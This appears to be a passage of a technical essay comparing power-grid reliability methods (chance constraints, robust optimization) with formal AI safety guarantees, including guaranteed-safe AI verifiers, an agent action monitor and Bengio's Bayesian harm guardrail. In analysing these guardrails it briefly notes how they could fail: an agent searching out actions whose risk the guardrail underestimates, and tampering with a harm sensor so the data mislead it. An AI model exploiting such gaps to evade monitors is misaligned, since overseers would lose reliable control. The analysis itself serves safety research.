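An outage on 9 August 2019 that affected more than a million customers prompted these reports. According to Bell, a brief short circuit on one overhead line made the voltage dip. Two large generating units should have stayed connected through the dip but did not, and protection devices apparently disconnected many small generators as well. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the relays cut off customers.

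Inertia was 210 GVA·s at the time, about twice the new minimum.

Even so, the combined losses pushed the frequency, which the rules are meant to protect, below its limit. Britain's list of events that must not cause an unacceptable frequency includes a fault on a single line, but planners had to make assumptions about how generators would respond to one. Bell thinks the present policy still amounts to assuming, when judging compliance, that every large generator will ride through such a fault, as the rules require. He also finds the rules too unclear for an investigation to establish exactly what the operator should have done.

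If two power stations both have faulty settings, one lightning strike on a nearby line can disconnect them together. Assuming that failures are independent would make losing both look almost impossible, because two stations that each fail at random twice a year would fail within ten minutes of each other about once in 6,600 years. Bell observes that every British event in the past 20 years that triggered automatic disconnection involved correlated failures.

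NESO's method now covers part of this problem. It counts how often two units have failed within ten minutes of each other and treats them as failing at the same instant, a cautious assumption. But as Bell reads the method, it derives these events from failures inside the units, even though the 2019 outage began with a network fault.

### Chance-constrained power flow

Reserve rules treat the grid as one pool, but each transmission line can carry only a limited amount of power. Operators use a calculation called *optimal power flow* to find the cheapest combination of power-station outputs that keeps every line within its limit. The ordinary version treats the wind forecast as exact. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012; published in *SIAM Review* in 2014) replaces the exact forecast with a probability distribution.

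The inputs are the network, the demand, the cost of each power station, and a forecast and error variance for each wind farm. The optimizer chooses each station's scheduled output pᵢ and the share αᵢ of any forecast error that the station offsets, with the shares adding up to 1. If total wind output is W megawatts above the forecast, station i produces pᵢ − αᵢW. Each line may exceed its limit with probability at most ε, and each station has similar constraints on its output.

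The method assumes independent Gaussian errors and a linear approximation of the power flows. The flow on each line is then Gaussian too, so by the earlier Gaussian formula, at ε = 1%, the mean flow plus 2.33 standard deviations must stay within the line's limit. The standard deviation depends on the shares αᵢ, so the optimizer can make a flow steadier by changing which stations respond to the wind. The problem is convex, and solving a typical case on a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

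For example, suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 MW carries cheap power from a windy north to the south, and the forecast error for northern wind has a standard deviation of 100 MW. If southern stations absorb the whole error, the flow on the line varies by the full error, and at ε = 1% the operator can schedule only 767 MW. If a northern gas plant absorbs half, the standard deviation of the flow falls to 50 MW and the operator can schedule 884 MW. The table assumes that the northern plant can absorb at most half the error, and that each megawatt kept off the line costs an extra £40 an hour because southern power is more expensive.

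| Method | Scheduled flow | Chance of overload if errors are Gaussian | Extra cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power flow | 1,000 MW | 50% | – |
| Gaussian, ε = 5% | 918 MW | 5% | £3,290 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1% | 884 MW | 1% | £4,650 |
| Gaussian, ε = 0.1% | 845 MW | 0.1% | £6,180 |
| Any distribution with this mean and variance, ε = 1% | 503 MW | practically zero | £19,900 |

Spending the first £3,290 removes nine-tenths of the overloads. The last row uses the distributionally robust multiplier of 9.95 instead of 2.33, and the line then runs at half capacity. An ambiguity set built around past forecast errors could give a cheaper schedule (see the section on ambiguity sets).

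Researchers have since relaxed the original assumptions. *Inverse Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2025) cites a 2017 version for correlated, non-Gaussian wind errors and a 2021 distributionally robust version that handles joint constraints. The reserve rules in Britain and Europe require none of these methods. The European rule uses a quantile of past imbalances, and NESO uses simulation to compare a few levels of inertia and response.

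The linear approximation also treats the voltage at every node as fixed, so a schedule can satisfy every chance constraint in the model while the real voltages move outside their safe limits.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

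Reserves had looked adequate. EPRI (2025), an American research institute, noted that they could cover a loss of 2,000 MW and that the grid had plenty of inertia. The problem was voltage, which operators control largely through *reactive power*. This power flows back and forth in the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines tend to raise it.

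The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from an official panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence. Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations on the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. They had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later and 928 MW a second after that, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

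Those three losses total 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW loss that Continental Europe plans for. Automatic relays disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but ENTSO-E concluded that this could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Disconnecting demand also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Containment reserve and the 99% rule cover imbalances between supply and demand, so they did not address the cause of the blackout. The large imbalance in Spain resulted from the voltage rise. There was also no record from which to estimate the probability of such an event, since ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first of its kind in Europe.

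One of Spain's voltage rules resembled a probabilistic limit. It required conventional generators to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time. The rule did not specify how quickly they should respond, and missing the target had no economic consequence. It also did not prevent many generators from missing the target at the same time. Many renewable generators kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to voltage.

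The disaster barely affected the official measure of frequency quality. Continental Europe's target is for frequency to be outside a narrow band around 50 Hz for at most 15,000 minutes a year. ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of 13,922 minutes for 2025, fewer than in either of the previous two years.

Britain has a similar gap. Bell lists disconnections caused by brief overvoltage among the risks that NESO's frequency report leaves out, and cites a proposal in which NESO acknowledges that British rules set no specific limits on such overvoltage.

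### SAGEflex

SAGEflex is a University of Oxford project, funded through the Safeguarded AI programme, to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and small batteries. Small changes in when these devices use power could together replace several large power stations. Calculating a schedule for all of them centrally would take too much computation and communication. The project uses *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many controllers learn to act together. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, such methods have not reached industrial use because they lack safety guarantees.

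Thomas Morstyn's team set out to write safety specifications and test problems of increasing size and complexity. It is also building software to train and compare controllers, which should eventually connect to the programme's "gatekeeper", a system that checks other AI systems. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page from Morstyn's laboratory, PSAL Oxford, lists two outputs from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method for coordinating large populations of devices that accounts for network limits and uncertainty. The other demonstrates that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by rapidly changing their processors' power use.

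Neither description includes a guaranteed violation probability. SAGEflex addresses the same basic problem as chance-constrained power flow, which is to keep a network within its limits when demand and supply are uncertain. However, its public descriptions don't mention a risk level, chance constraint or ambiguity set. They assign the guarantee to the gatekeeper, whose requirements the project is helping to define.

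Any such guarantee will depend on how the devices' failures are correlated. Suppose a million devices can each cut their demand by 3 kW when asked, and each has a 1% chance of not responding. If they fail independently, the grid loses about 30 MW of the expected 3,000 MW, give or take less than 1 MW. If they all run the same software and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, each device is as reliable as before, but the grid has a 1% chance of losing all 3,000 MW, far more than the 1,800 MW loss Britain is preparing for.

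Bell warns of both kinds of common cause: shared errors in control software, and many devices switching together when the price changes. For the second, he suggests a small random delay before each device switches. A model of the grid would also need to include which devices are running and where, but Bell reports that NESO's data on small generators and batteries are incomplete.

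## The guaranteed-safe AI bound written as a robust chance constraint

A gatekeeper that approves or rejects the SAGEflex controllers would need an exact statement of what to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give one for guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) in general, and most of it translates directly into distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

### The formal definition

Their main definition is in words and sets requirements for the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or even an estimate that is sure to be right only in the limit of unlimited computation.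 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a shorter version, in which the system meets its specification, or meets it with a probability that its designers can guarantee.

An appendix puts the definition into symbols:

- A *policy* π takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action.
- A *world model* m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions (a credal set) over the next state and observation.
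- A *safety specification* ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1.
- A *verifier* V takes the same two inputs and computes or estimates that number. Its answer is a set of values, such as an interval.

Together, these four make a GS AI system if the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set.

This leaves a lot open. The appendix doesn't specify whether ψ measures safety or danger, or how ψ should reduce a whole set of distributions to one number. In principle it could use the most favourable distribution. But where a world model lists several ways a person might behave, Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to check the specification for each of them, which points to the worst case. The natural choice is therefore

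ψ(π, m) = the largest probability, over all distributions that m allows, that the policy breaks the requirement,

with the range from 0 to ε as the permissible set.

### The two bounds side by side

| GS AI | Robust chance constraint | Reserve problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | Decision x | Reserve r |
| Credal set from the world model | Ambiguity set 𝒫 | All distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW |
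| Specification ψ | Constraint function f and its worst-case violation probability | Worst-case probability that the shortfall exceeds r |
| Permissible set | Risk level ε | 0 to 1% |
| Verifier V | Reformulation or sampling theorem | The formula σ²/(σ² + r²) |

With one step and a simple constraint, the two coincide. Suppose the run starts in a known state, the policy always buys r megawatts, and the world model returns the ambiguity set 𝒫 for the shortfall ξ. Then

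ψ(π, m) = the largest value of P(ξ > r) over all P in 𝒫,

and requiring this to be at most ε is exactly the robust chance constraint. For the set in the table, the verifier accepts a reserve of 995 MW, which has a worst-case violation probability of 1%, and rejects 500 MW, for which it is 3.8%.

The world model takes the action as an input, so it can include the reserve's effect on the shortfall, which the older methods treat as an extension. But the GS AI definition in this form contains only the constraint, with no cost to minimize. The verifier checks a policy that comes from elsewhere, and it would pass a policy of buying far more reserve than needed.

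At least one verifier for AI agents already uses DRO. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bounds the probability that an agent's next action would break a security policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. In the paper's example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool has a 10% chance of failing.

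If these events are independent, the agent leaks sensitive data with probability 27.2%. But nobody knows that they are, so the ambiguity set contains every joint distribution with those three probabilities. In the worst of these distributions, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, which raises the probability of a leak to 30%. A monitor that blocks actions at 30% or more would stop the agent if it used this worst-case probability, but would let it proceed if it assumed independence.

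The exact calculation needs a variable for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, but the answer can be too high, and then the monitor may block harmless actions. The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail.

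### Many steps

A world model that returns a set of distributions for each state and action defines a robust Markov decision process when used over many steps. The process is rectangular if the worst-case distribution can be chosen from each set separately. The bound is then too conservative when uncertainties are linked, as in the earlier example of windy and calm hours.

The main definition also permits a set of whole world models, which can preserve such links. Suilen and colleagues describe the finite version, a *multi-environment* Markov decision process, in which the opponent picks one complete model at the start and keeps it. The best policy is harder to find here because it may need memory and random choices. Checking a given policy is simpler if the set is small, since the verifier can test the policy against each model in turn and keep the worst result.

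The appendix also leaves open whether the opponent can change its choice when the same state and action recur. This makes no difference in a rectangular model if the policy depends only on the current state, but GS AI policies can use the whole history. Suppose a backup generator fails to start with an unknown probability between 0 and 50%. The operator tests it once and relies on it only if it starts. If the probability is fixed at p, the generator passes the test and then fails in an emergency with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. If the probability can change between the test and the emergency, the worst case is 50%. A verifier that allows such changes gives a valid bound in both cases, but the bound is looser than necessary if the probability is fixed.

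Despite the close match, Dalrymple and colleagues cite little of the older work. Their review of related research has headings for learning theory, formal verification, program synthesis, planning, probabilistic programming, safety engineering and the confinement of AI systems, but none for stochastic or robust optimization. The July 2024 version cites nothing on chance constraints, the scenario approach, DRO or robust Markov decision processes. Its closest references are on decisions with weighted sets of probabilities, robot motion under uncertainty, and a robust method for inferring goals from behaviour.

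At least one of them knew the field, since Alessandro Abate had also co-written the satellite study that used the scenario approach. They trace their three-part design to the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, citing a 1961 publication by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. But a reader who starts with their paper won't learn that other researchers have spent decades working out how large a set of distributions should be and what is lost by making it larger.

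### Partial observation

The battery operator could always see whether the battery was full, but a GS AI policy receives only observations, and the AI system may not know the states that the world model tracks. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study models that combine this limited view with sets of distributions. They know of no earlier work that solves such models for goals stated in logic instead of as rewards.

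The question is whether some policy can achieve a goal with at least a given probability in the worst case. If the policy and the opponent both see the full state, a short certificate can confirm either answer. If the policy sees only part of the state, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even when the goal is just to never enter a bad state.

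Their result is about finding a policy for a goal with no time limit. A GS AI verifier only has to check one policy, which is easier. If the policy has a finite memory, the verifier can treat each combination of world state and memory state as a single state, and only the opponent has choices left to make. This works for a simple controller, but a language model's memory includes the text it has read, and ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ different texts.

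### Requirements that are not simple events

A chance constraint can handle a rule about the order of events if ξ stands for the whole run. For example, an operator may require that the battery never stay low for more than three hours in a row. The verifier can add a counter of consecutive low hours to the state and require that it never reach four. Suilen and colleagues note that this kind of construction handles goals in *temporal logic*, a formal language for such rules. The construction adds states to the model but needs little new theory.

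Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications that do not describe an event in a single run. One of the logics they mention can express nested limits, such as "with probability 99%, the operator never reaches a state in which the chance of a shortage in the next hour is above 5%". Whether a run breaks this rule depends on both what happened and the unknown distribution, so f would need the distribution as an input. They also mention *hyperproperties*, which compare several runs. One example would be a rule that an assistant's public answers must be the same whatever a confidential file contains.

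### Harm compared with what would have happened

Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a definition of harm that uses a *causal model*, a set of equations that determine each quantity from its causes. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the *default utility* is that of a normal result in the circumstances. An action causes harm if its outcome has a utility below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

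Suppose an AI system recommends drug A to a patient who could have taken drug B, and the default utility is 0.5.

| Utility with drug A | Utility if the patient had taken drug B | Did the recommendation cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, although drug B would also have given a poor result |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | No, because drug B would have been no better |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | No, because the result is above the default |

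With a default of 0.7, the last case would count as harm too, so much depends on who sets the default.

This definition can be made to fit a chance constraint. Let ξ be everything about the patient that determines the response to both drugs. Harm is then an event that depends on the chosen drug and ξ, and a planner can limit its probability. But it may not be possible to determine that probability from the data. Suppose that in large trials where each patient takes only one drug, each drug leaves 10% of patients with a utility of 0.2 and the rest with 0.9. Drug A never causes harm if the same patients do badly on both drugs, but it harms 10% of all patients if different patients do badly on each. More trials of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases.

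An ambiguity set based on the trials has to include both possibilities, so the worst-case probability of harm is 10%. This is the probability of a bad result with drug A, so comparing it with drug B has not lowered the bound. A tighter bound requires knowing why patients respond as they do.

The world model in the formal definition has the same gap. It gives the probabilities of what follows each action, but not what would have followed a different action in the same circumstances. This definition of harm could be used only if the model's states included the hidden causes. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) avoids the problem by requiring only that harm be a yes-or-no event.

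### More than one specification

When nobody can write down exactly the right specification, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several, or a probability distribution over specifications. Chance constraints can already handle several specifications. Individual constraints limit the probability of breaking each one, and a joint constraint limits the probability of breaking any of them.

A distribution over specifications is harder to interpret. Suppose a policy never violates a specification that has 99% of the weight but always violates another that has 1%. Its average violation probability is 1%, so it meets a 1% limit, even though it will always cause a violation if the unlikely specification is the right one. An operations researcher could treat the unknown specification as part of ξ, but would have no record of past specifications from which to estimate the weights.

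### Where the older methods fall on the verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which may be improvised (1), standardized (2) or generated at random from templates (3) |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, without (4) or with (5) access to the system's internal states |
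| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever; level 7 starts where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | A formula for how much a finite search has left uncovered |
| 9 | A sound bound, so that the true probability of failure is never above the stated value |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, although their main definition also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.

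A DRO reformulation belongs at level 9 because it proves a bound for every distribution in the ambiguity set. The bound for a known mean and variance reaches level 10, since its proof takes only a few lines.

The scenario approach doesn't fit cleanly into level 8 or level 9. Its bound is false with probability up to β, so it isn't sound in level 9's sense. Like level 8, it gives a formula for a finite number of samples, but the formula limits the probability of a violation, whereas level 8 measures how much of the system's possible states the search has covered.

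Ranking the scenario approach below level 9 can also be misleading. With 1,375 independent records, the grid operator gets a 1% limit that is false with probability at most one in a million, whatever the shape of the distribution. A level 9 proof that assumes a bell curve has no β, but the chance that the bell curve is wrong is surely much greater than one in a million. The scale omits this risk because it rates only the verifier, and Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models separately.

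A planner can raise the verifier's level by moving β into the world model, for example by using a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − β. This puts the verifier at level 9, but the whole guarantee can still be false with probability β.

The monitor for AI agents works this way. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest estimating a tool's failure rate from trials and using the upper end of a confidence interval. By their formula, a redaction tool that never fails in 29 trials has a failure rate of at most 9.8%, with 95% confidence. The bound on leaks is sound only if the true failure rate is within that limit. If all three probabilities in the file example came from separate 95% intervals, Boole's inequality would guarantee only 85% confidence that all three limits are correct.

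The formal definition allows a verifier to use random numbers, which permits the scenario approach, but it sets no limit on how often the verifier may be wrong. This matters when a verifier checks many policies. If it accepts each unsafe policy with probability one in a million, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a million unsafe policies.

The definition also lets a verifier run indefinitely and return increasingly accurate answers. (As printed, the condition makes the set of possible values grow over time. It should presumably shrink.)

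### When the world model is wrong

Even a level 10 proof is only about the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of such errors in a footnote. Suppose a proof shows that a policy always meets its specification in the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.

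| Chance of model error per step | Guarantee over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step therefore supports a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps.

Like the earlier per-step limits, δ must hold whatever happened in previous steps, though the footnote doesn't say so. If a model is certain to be wrong exactly once in a run of 1,000 steps, at a random step, the chance of an error at any given step is 0.1%, but the chance of an error during the run is 100%, so there is no guarantee for the run. At the other extreme, if there is a 0.1% chance that the whole model is wrong and it is otherwise right throughout, the guarantee is 99.9% for a run of any length.

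The calculation is also pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation. If an error could cause a violation at only ten of the 1,000 steps, the guarantee would be 99%. To get this tighter guarantee, the designer has to include the possible errors in the world model as sets of distributions, so that the verifier can compute their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend including model uncertainty in the world model.

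They suggest two further protections. One is to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again. The guarantee is 90.5% for a period of 100 steps, but still only 37% for ten consecutive periods unless the designers correct the model along the way. The other is to monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a safe backup. If the monitor caught 99% of errors in time, whatever had happened before, the effective error rate would fall to 0.001% per step and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise to 99%. The designers would then need evidence for the 99% detection rate, including for kinds of error that nobody has seen before.

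## Bounding harm with a Bayesian posterior

The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) lets a world model return a set of distributions but gives no method for choosing it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Yoshua Bengio and six colleagues first posted in 2024, derives such a set from data. Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes checking each action just before the AI system takes it. Bengio explains that tests before release cover only a sample of cases, whereas a check at run time only needs to cover the current one.

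### Theories, priors and posteriors

A *theory* is a full probabilistic description of the world. It gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and to harm after any action in any situation. The *prior* P(τ) is the weight of theory τ before any data arrive. The *posterior* is its weight after the data D:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / (the sum of the same product over all theories).

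Suppose three theories remain after some data, and the AI system proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.0077, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. But only one theory is true, and nobody knows which. If theory 3 is true, the action has a 50% chance of causing harm.

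Taking the worst case over all the theories gives a bound of 0.5. Such a bound is safe but rarely useful, because a long list of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster from any action. As a compromise, the guardrail can ignore theories that the data have made implausible. If it keeps only theories whose posterior is at least 5% of the highest one, theory 3 drops out and the bound is 0.02.

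### The result for independent data

The first theorem assumes a countable list of theories, no two of which give the same distribution of observations. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from it. Then, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior tends to 1, and there is a number of observations N after which the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability always gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory does.

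The proof is that once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does.

In the table, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.005, so this rule picks theory 3 and returns 0.5. The rule can also underestimate the probability of harm when there is little data. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.5, and a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1, the rule picks the false theory and returns 0.1. The theorem gives no value for N, so a user can't tell when this error is no longer possible.

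The ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows faster when their predictions differ more. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of this ratio by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two theories' predictions. If shortages occur in 1% of hours and the rival theory predicts 2%, the ratio takes about 1,500 independent hours to grow by a factor of 100.

### The result without independence

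An AI system's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are seldom independent. The second theorem drops the assumption of independence. For any confidence parameter β, with probability at least 1 − β, the true theory's posterior never falls below β times its prior, however much data the system observes.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory and one rival each have a posterior of 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. The true theory gives a warning light a 50% chance of coming on, and the rival gives it 90%. If the light comes on, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.357 and the reciprocal rises to 2.8. If it stays off, the posterior rises to 0.833 and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. Both outcomes are equally likely under the true theory, so the average reciprocal is still 2.

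This holds for any set of theories. Each observation z multiplies the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability the true theory assigns to z and m(z) is the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities all the theories assign to z. Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average multiplier is the sum of m(z) over the possible observations, which is at most 1. The probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the observations don't need to be independent.

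A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is unlikely to climb far above its starting value. Under Jean Ville's 1939 inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/β times that value is at most β. The researchers compare it to a share price. If the price had more than a 1% chance of rising a hundredfold, buying the share and waiting would make money on average.

Misleading evidence can permanently lower the posterior on the true theory, though. Suppose the true theory assigns a 1% chance to a particular first observation, its only rival assigns it 100%, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. In the 1% of cases where that observation occurs, the odds shift against the true theory by a factor of 100, and no later data can shift them back.

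### The rule for acting

To turn this into a guardrail, rank the theories by posterior. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than β times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − β the true theory is always among those kept, and therefore

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept theories,

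at every time and for every action. The AI system may act only if every kept theory puts the probability of harm at or below the risk level ε.

With α at 5%, this rule keeps theories 1 and 2 in the example, as the simpler cut-off does. But if the three theories started with equal priors, β has to be above 15%, and lowering it to 1% requires an α below 0.33%, which brings theory 3 back and raises the bound to 0.5.

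A single β covers every check the guardrail ever makes, so the chance of a false bound doesn't grow with the number of checks. The risk of harm still accumulates across actions. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the probability that at least one causes harm is 93%.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had a known list of ten binary features. A hidden list of ten binary values determined which features paid off, and each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent started with equal priors on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and favoured options with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the best-paying options were also the most dangerous.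 An episode also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every option.

They ran 10,000 episodes for each of several guardrails and risk levels. One guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know. It almost eliminated explosions at strict risk levels but allowed many at ε = 10%, as expected from the 93% figure.

With a small α, the new rule rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bandit breaks the assumptions of the rule for independent data, which was about as cautious as the new rule with a small α.

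The theorem is little help in choosing a practical α here. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. In a separate test without a guardrail, the bound held at larger values of α much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

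### How the rule compares with robust optimization

In distributionally robust optimization (DRO) terms, the kept theories are an ambiguity set, and the rule is a robust chance constraint on the next action. Unlike a divergence ball, this set has no radius, and it can contain two very different theories with nothing in between. It can also contain two theories that fit all the data so far equally well but predict different results for an action nobody has tried, which matters for an AI system that does new things. The data don't change the ratio of their posterior probabilities, so both can stay in the set.

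Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, had already used the same reciprocal argument to build similar sets, which contain the true value at all times with probability at least 1 − β. In one example, they drew balls from an urn containing 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, they could conclude from their 95% sets that green was in the majority.

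Their rule keeps every theory whose posterior is more than β times its prior, so the user doesn't need to know the true theory's prior. A poor prior only makes the sets wider. With an infinite list of theories, however, this rule would keep every strange theory that the data haven't contradicted, including some that would predict disaster. The guardrail's rule always keeps a finite number of theories, but it protects the user only if the true theory had a large enough prior.

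Operations researchers have combined posteriors with ambiguity sets in other ways. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put a divergence ball around each theory, find the worst case in each ball, and average the worst cases, weighted by the posterior. Their method assumes independent data. With a total variation radius of 0.01, it would give the example action a harm probability of 0.0177, because theory 3 still has a weight of only 1% in the average.

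*Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) takes the worst case over a single set informed by the posterior. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) gives two versions. One is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior average, and the other limits the average divergence from the individual theories. In the example, the first version gives about 0.023 with a radius of 0.01.

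These balls offer some protection when every theory on the list is wrong. Shapiro and colleagues show that the posterior then settles on the theory closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ball can cover the remaining gap, but the guardrail's rule has no margin for it.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories put heads at 60% and 40%. After 100 tosses, having ten more heads than tails is unremarkable, yet it gives odds of 58 to 1 for the first theory. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If only one theory predicts harm, the guardrail's verdict can swing too.

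A very long list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it gives each theory less weight. One common prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so for β = 1% the cut-off α must be below 10⁻³⁰³. A rival of the same length, with a shortage rate of 2% instead of the true 1%, would stay in the set through about 25 years of independent hourly data, compared with about 11 weeks if there were only three equally weighted theories.

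The posterior also has to be computed, and exact computation is infeasible for realistic theories. The researchers suggest training neural networks to approximate it, and they note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The optimizer's curse can also recur here, because an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

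The guardrail might be too cautious even with perfect computation, because some simple theories that fit any amount of data may still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies agents that have no mentor and face errors they can't undo, but can abstain and receive zero reward.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor reports it. While the sensor works, the two make the same predictions, and a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data would wrongly favour the second theory.

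### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others proposed a broader design called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict the world without having goals. One proposed use is to block risky actions by other AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing Scientist AI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the central component of the system it describes. Training moves the Predictor's answers towards the posterior probability of any statement given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it releases an answer.

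A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of ln 2, it blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds. It would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.77% but allow one that raises it from 30% to 35%, although the first increase is 0.67 percentage points and the second is 5.

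This guardrail uses the posterior average rather than the worst plausible theory, so in the three-theory example its estimate would be 0.77%. The earlier theorem bounds the true probability of harm, whereas the new argument concerns the probability of harm under the posterior. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether the posterior reflects the real hazards.

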